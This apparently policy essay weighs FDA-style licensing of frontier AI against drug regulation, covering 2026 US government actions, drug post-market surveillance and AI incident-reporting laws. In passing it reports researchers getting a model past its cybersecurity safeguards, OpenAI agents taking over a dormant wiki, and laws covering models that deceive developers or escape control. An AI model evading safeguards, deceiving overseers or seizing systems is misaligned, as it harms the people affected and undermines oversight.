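In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence.

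The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary review could miss dangerous systems if major developers declined to take part. Within ten days, the government showed that it could pressure a developer in another way.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

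The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards were meant to prevent. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same work, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

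Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations.

On 26 June, before Anthropic's models had returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

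The Fable 5 order was closer to a drug recall than to a refused licence, because the model was already on sale. GPT-5.6 is the better example of approval before release. The government did not publish test results that would explain its decision in either case.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. In early November the White House's cyber office refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

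### Was it worse than an FDA for AI?

Critics from different political camps called this a licensing system in disguise. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, made the case again for the legal website Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) observed that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

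Dean Ball, who had worked on the administration's AI strategy as a White House staff member, reached a similar conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch. He noted that the post did not give OpenAI's views. Ball complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration, and predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. They approved GPT-5.6 twelve days later, before they had finished the framework. His prediction was wrong, but the approval supports his complaint, because the company had no published standard to meet and the public could not tell why officials had changed their answer.

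The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI but argued that the White House's informal system was worse. The FDA has to follow an established procedure and decide on technical grounds, whereas the White House could pick whichever legal tool was available and negotiate in private. The table compares the two systems.

| | Drug approval | Frontier models, June to November 2026 |
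|---|---|---|
| Statute | The laws of 1938 and 1962 give the FDA its veto | No licensing law; an executive order that disclaims licensing, and export controls |
| Published standard | Proof that the drug is safe and effective, with public guidance on the evidence | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Deadline | A target of 6 to 10 months for the FDA's decision | Up to 30 days of access for the government, but no date by which it must decide |
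| Reasons | The FDA tells the company in writing why it won't approve the drug | No public account of a specific threat from Fable 5 |
| Appeal | A hearing at the FDA, then a federal appeals court | No procedure in the order, which creates no rights that a company can enforce in court |

Cato is right about procedure. A company that fails to get a drug approved knows what it must fix and can challenge the decision, while Anthropic had to negotiate with the people who had shut down its product. Anthropic would also have had difficulty suing over the export controls, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review.

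The informal system was, however, much faster than the FDA. GPT-5.6 waited about two weeks for a broad launch and Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, while a drug company waits months for a decision. Some developers might prefer a quick, arbitrary decision to a slow, fair one, at least while the decisions go their way, so a law would have to offer them both speed and fairness.

The episode is also weak evidence about licensing in general. Approval regulation ties a decision to the results of required tests, but Cato notes that Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe before the government reversed its position. Politics may also have mattered, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the two fell out over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*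 suggested that the shutdown was part of that feud, and called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system." Nobody outside the government can rule this out, which is a good argument for requiring the government to publish its reasons for such decisions.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* places the order in a wider pattern of governing through broad executive discretion, without ordinary rulemaking. On that view, the administration chose to leave out procedure and would not necessarily add it if it had more time or staff.

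Officials have a reason to keep some details secret, but not the whole framework. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them and help attackers learn what the government worries about. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. An AI regulator could similarly publish the level of ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret.

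Conner, Cato and the Atlantic Council all want Congress to replace the informal system with a law, but they disagree about how much power it should give the government. Conner would let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to define each agency's job and make the Commerce Department's testing centre the lead evaluator. Cato wants rules that apply only to significant risks.

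### Would licensing slow innovation?

The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) objects that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so a formal review would often be obsolete before it ended. Developers might also move to countries with fewer rules. R Street would rather strengthen the agencies that already regulate particular uses of AI, since judging safety in transport takes different knowledge from judging it in medicine.

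Ball objects that developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, and that each week of review shortens that period. The FDA's usual ten-month review could last longer than the model's time at the frontier. If every American developer faced the same wait, none would lose its place to another, but all could lose ground to foreign developers that faced no review.

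An AI review could be much faster than a drug review. Researchers may have to follow patients in a cancer trial for years, but testers can run a model thousands of times in a week. The regulator could also approve a plan for small updates in advance and save full reviews for major releases. This answers most of R Street's point about weekly updates, as long as officials don't treat every change as a major one.

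Ball's more difficult point is that developers can't perfect safeguards in a laboratory, because they need to see how large numbers of people use a model. Drug trials partly solve this problem by giving a drug to more people in stages while watching for harm. A frontier licence could work the same way, and GPT-5.6's limited launch looked a little like this. But Ball also worries that a small group of powerful organisations would get the best models first. A fair system would need public rules for choosing early users, and the 2026 framework had none.

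Cost is also a concern, especially for small developers. Stein cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost less than 2% for models under the strictest rules, but accepts that an FDA-style system would go further. Dunlop points out that the cost of computing power and data already limits frontier development to a few rich companies, and that the European Medicines Agency helps smaller drug firms with its procedures and may reduce their fees. Similar support for AI developers would help a start-up with a promising model, but not a volunteer project with no money for testing.

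R Street also warns that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Charging developers fees could make this worse. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's dependence on industry fees gives drug companies leverage over it, because the agency has to account to them for its budget. This risk would be lower if the fees gave developers no seat on a board, as with the fees banks pay the Comptroller of the Currency.

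Hatheway answers the innovation argument by citing a survey in which 54% of people were wary of AI, and argues that independent testing would make them more willing to use it. That is plausible, but some may be wary for reasons that a safety licence would not address, such as worry about their jobs. The better reply is that a delay of a few weeks is worth accepting if it stops a seriously dangerous release. Whether a delay would stop one depends on the quality of the tests, which is still the weakest part of the case for licensing.

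### Would a licence restrict speech?

Unlike drugs, AI models write essays and answer questions about politics, so licensing them raises concerns about free speech. R Street argues that if computer code is speech, then algorithms are too, and warns that officials could use compulsory audits to interfere with what people read. Cato fears that an AI regulator would punish companies that are out of political favour. Conner worries more specifically that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content in return for approving its release.

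American courts have not settled whether licensing AI models would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that licensing exports of encryption source code did violate it, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

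Those protections might resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), an older censorship case in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state film board had to license a film promptly or go to court and prove that it could ban it. Under a drug-style licence, by contrast, the company has to prove its case before its product can go on the market. If courts treated weights as speech, a regulator might be unable to put the burden of proof on the developer, a requirement Dunlop saw as one of the FDA's most useful lessons.

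A narrow law would be most likely to survive a legal challenge. It could let the regulator refuse a model only for specified abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons, and forbid the regulator to consider the political views in a model's output. It could also require the government to defend any refusal in court within a few weeks. Developers would then have a quick way to expose a politically motivated decision, but officials would need solid evidence of danger ready when they refused a model.

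## How are a drug's side-effects found after it is licensed?

Drug trials are too small to find rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, since at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5%. But a trial of this size would miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 about 74% of the time. If a million people later took the drug, about 100 of them would suffer that harm.

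As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* patients taking a drug has a particular side-effect, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A company would therefore need to give the drug to about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. Trials are often less likely to detect a harm than their size suggests, because half the patients may be taking a placebo. With 1,500 people on the drug, the chance of missing that 1-in-10,000 harm is 86%.

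Trials can also miss a much more frequent harm if it looks like an ordinary illness. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial without the drug, and the drug raises that to 1.5%. On average, 15 of the 1,500 people on placebo would have one, compared with 22 or 23 of the 1,500 on the drug. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so the company could easily dismiss it. Yet the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks among a million users.

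Patients in trials tend to be healthier than the people who later take the drug. Companies often leave out pregnant women, frail old people and patients who take several other medicines, and most trials end before anyone has taken the drug for many years. Regulators therefore rely on post-market monitoring, the collection of evidence about a product's harms after its release.

### Reports from doctors, patients and companies

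The oldest method is to ask people to report the side-effects they see. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide, and named it after the form that doctors filled in. The European Medicines Agency has run EudraVigilance, a database of such reports, since 2001. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System to replace seven databases, which had handled about 6 million reports a year on products from vaccines to pet food. The new system publishes reports as they arrive, whereas the old drug database was updated once a quarter.

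An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event. People describe the same problem in different words, so the FDA codes events with a standard medical dictionary so its staff can count similar cases together.

Companies have legal deadlines. An event is serious if, for example, it kills or disables the patient or puts them in hospital.

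| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main system for drugs | Adverse Event Monitoring System | Yellow Card | EudraVigilance |
| Doctors | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory in some countries |
| Patients | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Companies: serious events | 15 days, if the event is not already on the label | 15 days | 15 days |
| Companies: other events | In regular reports, quarterly for three years and then yearly | 90 days | 90 days |

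Most American reports of side-effects reach the FDA through drug manufacturers, which must report the complaints they receive from doctors and patients. The FDA gets far more information this way than volunteers would send it directly. The company also usually hears about a problem first and writes the account that the FDA reads.

### Finding a signal

Nobody can read millions of reports closely, so regulators use statistics to find signals, patterns in the reports suggesting that a drug may cause a particular harm. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Britain's regulator uses it on Yellow Card reports, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. Suppose a database holds these reports:

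| | Mention liver failure | Mention other events only | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug under study | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Liver failure appears in 20 of the 400 reports on the drug (5%) and in 500 of the 50,000 reports on other drugs (1%), a ratio of 5. If the drug were like the others, about four of its reports would mention liver failure.

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* (2025) uses a typical test for a signal. The test requires at least three cases and a ratio of at least 2. To guard against chance results, it also requires a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared statistic of about 62 and an interval from 3.2 to 7.7.

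The ratio is a good reason to investigate the drug. It doesn't mean that people who take the drug are five times as likely to get liver failure, because it is calculated only from reports, without a count of how many people take the drug. The drug might also be a treatment for hepatitis, in which case many of its users already had damaged livers.

The ratio can also change while the number of liver failures reported for the drug stays the same. If the drug became known for causing rashes and attracted 600 extra reports of them, liver failure would make up 20 of 1,000 reports and the ratio would fall from 5 to 2. If another, notorious drug added 1,500 reports of liver failure to the "other drugs" row, the ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.3 and the test would miss the problem.

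One remedy is to calculate the ratios within a therapeutic area instead of against every other drug in the database. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (2014) tried this with four drugs in EudraVigilance. Comparing a diabetes drug with other diabetes drugs removes some false signals that come from the disease. But if all the drugs in the group cause the same harm, the comparison could hide it.

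### From a signal to a decision

After finding a signal, medical reviewers read the individual cases. They check whether the harm began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped, and whether it returned if the patient took the drug again. They also look for other explanations, such as a virus, heavy drinking or a second medicine. Liver failure that began two days before the first pill is not evidence against the drug, although the case may have helped to raise the ratio. The evidence is much stronger when a patient's liver recovers off the drug and worsens on it again, but doctors rarely restart a drug that they think caused life-threatening harm.

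Reviewers then ask whether there is a plausible biological mechanism and whether higher doses do more damage. If the cases remain ambiguous, reviewers may need a study of health records or a new trial.

The FDA must publish a quarterly list of potential signals. Listing a drug means only that the agency is evaluating a possible risk, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, and patients should not take it as advice to stop their treatment. Publishing early lets doctors watch for the problem, but it may frighten patients off a drug that turns out to be safe.

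The FDA may decide that the drug doesn't cause the harm and do nothing. Otherwise it can order more research or a change to the label. The strongest label change is a boxed warning at the top. The FDA can also restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply the drug. It approved thalidomide on such terms in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and women taking it who could become pregnant must have regular pregnancy tests. As a last resort, the FDA can suspend or withdraw a drug. Carpenter and Ezell note that this power makes the original approval reversible, though by then patients may depend on the drug and the company has a large business to defend.

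### What the reports leave out

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Doctors are busy, and many don't suspect that the drug caused the reaction. People are also more likely to report a strange reaction to a new drug than a familiar one to an old drug, so analysts can't estimate the true number of reactions by multiplying the reports by a fixed number.

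Reports also don't include the number of people who took the drug. Fifty reports of liver failure would be alarming for a drug with 10,000 users but might be due to chance for one with 50 million. *A real-world disproportionality analysis of cyclosporine* gives this as the reason researchers compare shares of reports instead of calculating rates of harm.

Publicity can affect the number of side-effect reports more than anything else. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients and colour of the tablets sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The country had received 14 reports of adverse reactions to the drug in 30 years. After newspapers and television covered patients' complaints, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months. Tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets. Some patients may have had real trouble with the switch, but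 nobody could work out how many from the number of reports.

Active surveillance avoids some of these problems because analysts search health records for harms without waiting for anybody to report them. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build such a system, and after a long pilot the agency launched it in full in 2016 as Sentinel. It draws on insurance claims and other records covering more than 100 million people. The insurers and health systems keep their own data but arrange it in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, and they run it and return mostly totals, so the agency can study millions of patients without collecting all their files in one place.

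Suppose the records show 200,000 people who started a new drug and 200,000 similar people who started an older one. If 40 in the first group and 20 in the second went to hospital with liver failure within a year, the rates are 20 and 10 per 100,000. The FDA would then know how common the harm was and how it compared with the older drug, even if none of the 60 patients' doctors had filed a report.

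After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in October 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. But all blood thinners cause bleeding, and doctors seldom reported it for warfarin, which they had prescribed for more than 50 years. In 2012, in an early test of Sentinel's pilot system, the FDA compared new users of the two drugs and found that serious bleeding was about half as common on dabigatran.

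The comparison was quick but did not adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients did, and found that dabigatran users had fewer strokes and deaths than warfarin users but more bleeding from the stomach and gut. The pilot had been right to cast doubt on the alarming reports, but it was wrong about stomach and gut bleeding, one of the main kinds.

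Health records can make drug comparisons misleading because doctors choose drugs for a reason, and people on the new drug may be sicker or healthier than people on the old one. Insurance claims exist to get bills paid, so they usually leave out smoking, diet and medicines bought without a prescription. A new drug may also have too few users for a useful comparison in its first year, when a warning would save the most people. Voluntary reports are still useful then, since a single alert doctor can describe a reaction that nobody had thought to search for.

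### Drugs taken together

Testing every combination of drugs would be impossible. With 1,500 drugs on the market, there are more than 1.1 million possible pairs, not counting combinations of three or more. Companies therefore study how the body breaks down a new drug, often with liver enzymes in a laboratory, and run small trials with medicines likely to interfere with it.

After approval, analysts look for harms that are more common when patients take two drugs together than the drugs' separate effects would explain. Suppose muscle breakdown appears in 1% of reports on patients taking drug A but not B, 2% of reports on those taking B but not A, and 12% of reports on those taking both. If the two effects added up, the last figure would be about 3%, so 12% suggests that the drugs interact. But an analyst who checked all 1.1 million pairs of drugs for one side effect, using a test that gives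 a false alarm one time in 1,000, would get about 1,100 false alarms.

Researchers need to check patterns found in side-effect reports against other data. In 2011 Nicholas Tatonetti, Russ Altman and colleagues searched the FDA's reports and found signs that paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, raised blood sugar when people took both. They then checked the records of patients at three medical centres. Blood sugar had risen by an average of 19 milligrams per decilitre after patients began taking both drugs, and by 48 in those with diabetes. Neither drug had that effect alone. Few doctors would have reported this, because a modest rise in blood sugar is easy to blame on diet.

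Doctors don't always avoid a drug interaction after it is found. Cerivastatin, another cholesterol drug, could cause fatal muscle breakdown, especially with gemfibrozil, which slows its removal from the body. Since 1999, the American label had included an instruction not to combine the two drugs, but some doctors still did. When Bayer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001, the FDA knew of 31 American deaths, and 12 of those patients had also taken gemfibrozil.

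### The Vioxx case

The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. Merck marketed it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. To prove this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, which gave 8,076 patients either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients on it had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The article that reported the trial in November 2000 counted only 17 heart attacks on Vioxx, leaving out three that happened after a cut-off date.

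Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that Vioxx had done no damage. This was possible, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot. But naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, a far bigger effect than aspirin has. A trial against a placebo could have settled the question, but Merck never completed one designed to measure the risk to the heart.

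FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but Vioxx's label did not mention them until April 2002. At the time the agency could not order a company to change a label, so it spent over a year negotiating the wording with the manufacturer. Congress gave the FDA that power in 2007, largely because of Vioxx.

The decisive evidence came from a trial that Merck designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Merck gave 2,586 patients either the drug or a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another harm from blood clots, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

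The side-effect was not rare, as the extra risk in that trial was about seven patients per 1,000 each year. Voluntary reports were a poor way to find it because many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, and a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Health records worked better. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues studied 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan and found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease compared with a similar drug. They estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases in the United States. This estimate is rough because it applies risks measured in trials to everyone with a prescription.

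Graham told the Senate in November 2004 that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, which they denied. The AI Now Institute counts whistleblowers among the people who strengthen the FDA's monitoring. A team led by Peter Jüni pooled the published and unpublished trials in 2004 and concluded that the danger of Vioxx was already clear by the end of 2000, so better statistics alone would not have got it withdrawn sooner. Whether the same agency should both approve and monitor drugs is a separate question.

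### How often approved drugs need action

The FDA approved 560 new drugs between 2001 and 2019 and later took safety action on 130 of them, or 23% (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*). The count covers withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and official safety announcements, over a typical follow-up of 12 years. An earlier study of 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 found a higher share, 32% (reported in Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Only three of the 123 actions in that study were withdrawals. The newer share is probably lower in part because there has been less time for safety problems to emerge in drugs approved in the 2010s.

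Doernberg and colleagues also tested whether the 2007 law, which strengthened the FDA's powers after Vioxx, made a difference. Within five years of approval, the agency had acted on 21% of the drugs approved before the law took effect and 14% of those approved after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on in those five years, the typical time from approval to first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is encouraging, though it doesn't prove that the law helped. The FDA also acted much sooner on drugs with "breakthrough" status, a faster route for promising treatments, as one would expect if quicker development leaves more to discover after approval.

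At most 12 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval (23%) later had a boxed warning, announcement or withdrawal, the same share as for new drugs in general. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found safety actions for 36 of the 52 (69%), but they also counted ordinary new warnings on the label, which Doernberg's team left out.

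Mooghali and colleagues also found that the FDA took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include safety analyses, but only 24 of the other 39. The agency may have asked for those analyses because the 13 drugs already looked riskier. The researchers suggest another explanation, that people find more harm when they look for it. If they are right, a drug may have a clean record only because nobody has studied it closely.

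### Follow-up studies that arrive late

When doubts remain at approval, the FDA often asks the company for more research. It can legally require some studies, and the company commits in writing to others. Before 2007 the agency had to rely much more on these commitments (Mezher 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*).

Companies have often been slow to complete follow-up studies. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, looked at the drugs approved in 2008 and found that about five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments. The record has not clearly improved. According to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, 489 (30%) of the 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024 were off schedule. The table shows the status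 of the 316 studies that the agency required in the 2018 financial year.

| Status in September 2024 | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 | 35% |
| Delayed | 75 | 24% |
| Company released from the duty | 64 | 20% |
| Under way and on schedule | 33 | 10% |
| Final report with the FDA | 19 | 6% |
| Not yet due to start | 13 | 4% |

Some of the delays are reasonable. Patients may not want to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug. The FDA also counts a study as delayed if it has missed its original timetable, even when the agency has accepted that the study needs more time. The agency sometimes releases a company from a required study, for instance because the study has become impossible or the drug has left the market.

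*FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* found that by September 2018, companies had fulfilled, or been released from, 52% of the studies required in 2014. For studies required in 2020, the share after the same length of time was 43%, according to the FDA's figures. The pandemic disrupted many trials and probably explains some of the drop, but there is no sign of improvement.

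Companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, according to a July 2026 study reported by Al-Faruque (2026) in *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. But these trials must be a small part of the total, so the study can't show that most required research gets done. The 88 trials belonged to only 59 of the 370 drugs in the study, whereas *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of 110 drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 had at least one required study, and the FDA has set about 300 such studies a year since 2018. Even among the trials in the 2026 study, companies published the results of 94% of those on whether the drug worked and only 75% of those on safety.

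*New Drug Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments in the US* (2022), a review of 27 earlier studies and many government reports, found that over half of follow-up studies produced new information for doctors or led to regulatory action, such as a change to the label, but that no more than two-thirds were completed.

The FDA can fine a company that misses deadlines for a required post-approval study without good cause, but *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement* found that the agency had not used this authority. The maximum fine for one case is $10 million, while Vioxx earned Merck about $2.5 billion a year. A company can keep selling an approved drug while the study is late, and the results may do nothing but reduce sales.

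## Could harm from AI be tracked as side-effects are?

Drug regulators find rare side-effects by collecting millions of reports, many of them about minor problems, and searching them for patterns. Several laws now require AI companies to report failures too, but mostly just the serious ones. A regulator that gets a few such reports a year can investigate each one, but it has too few to discover a harm that nobody has yet connected with a particular model.

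### What companies must report

In the European Union, the duties come from three articles of the AI Act. Article 72 requires providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor how the systems perform after release. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires similar reports on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means frontier models. In the United States, the duties come from state laws.

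| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 72 | Nobody: providers of high-risk systems monitor them under their own written plans | Any data on how the system performs | Continuous | Nothing |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the authority of the country where the incident happened | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | No duty to publish |
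| EU, Article 55 | Developers of frontier models, to the EU's AI Office | Much the same list, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under a code of practice | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
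| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | A definition close to California's | 72 hours | A yearly report by the office |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Illinois has passed SB 315, which is similar to the other two states' laws and also takes effect in January 2027.

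The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights. The developer must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

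California's law covers far fewer cases than the rules for drugs, which count one patient's stay in hospital as serious. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and began inside a test, so the law probably didn't require a report. OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the EU's AI Act required this but may not require a report of the next such incident.

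In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also reported an episode in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The compliance consultant Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the episode hardly fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure stopped working. The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was on time. It is encouraging that OpenAI reported an incident it was not clearly required to report. But the company was under heavy public scrutiny that month, and a less prominent developer might have read the definition more narrowly.

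Hennis also notes that near misses appear three times in the code of practice but nowhere in the Act. Under the code, a near miss can be a reason for a developer to reassess its own risks, but the developer doesn't have to report it. European airlines, by contrast, must report near collisions to the authorities.

### When do the European duties apply?

The EU AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

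Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, kept their original date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that they already apply to AI in regulated products. But the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that the duty does not yet cover anyone. The Omnibus also exempts most systems that go on sale before the postponed dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells hiring software therefore has a good argument that it need not report anything until December 2027.

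The delay does not affect frontier models. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It released a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its announcement. The draft is unfinished, with bracketed dots in place of some examples. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. In the meantime, Spain's AI regulator has published its own guides to monitoring and incident reports, as Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes.

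The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* answers some practical questions. A condition that puts one patient in hospital can count as serious harm to health, much as it does for drugs. The harm can be indirect, for example if an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours, and must report it to the authorities itself if the provider doesn't answer within another 24. A disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, for instance if a substation must be rebuilt. On that reading, an AI system that blacked out a city for two days without damaging equipment or hurting anyone might not have caused a serious incident.

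The draft also explains how Article 73 fits with older reporting laws. Makers of AI medical devices report injuries under device law and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. Similar exceptions cover many power companies, water companies and banks, while AI in cars and aircraft is outside Article 73. This saves companies from reporting the same event twice, but if a hospital, a bank and a carmaker all had trouble with the same underlying model, their reports would go to different authorities on different forms.

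### Telling the authorities before changing the system

Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring a provider to tell the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry. The draft guidance's examples include updating software, changing settings, overwriting training data and editing log files.

Suppose an update makes exam-marking software fail many dyslexic candidates. The provider will want to restore the previous version the same evening, and it can do so as soon as it has informed the authorities, because the rule requires notice, not permission. If the provider runs the software on its own servers, it can first save a copy of the faulty version for investigators, then restore the old one so that nobody else gets a wrong mark.

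The rule only mentions changes that a provider makes as part of an investigation, but a routine update could destroy the same evidence. The draft guidance covers any change that could harm the inquiry, but a draft has little weight in court. Article 55 contains no such rule for frontier models. The Omnibus does let the AI Office order companies to keep data and documents about systems it supervises. These generally include systems that a developer has built on its own model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). But the AI Office can only give such an order after it hears about the problem, when a developer may already have deleted the logs.

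### Databases made from news stories

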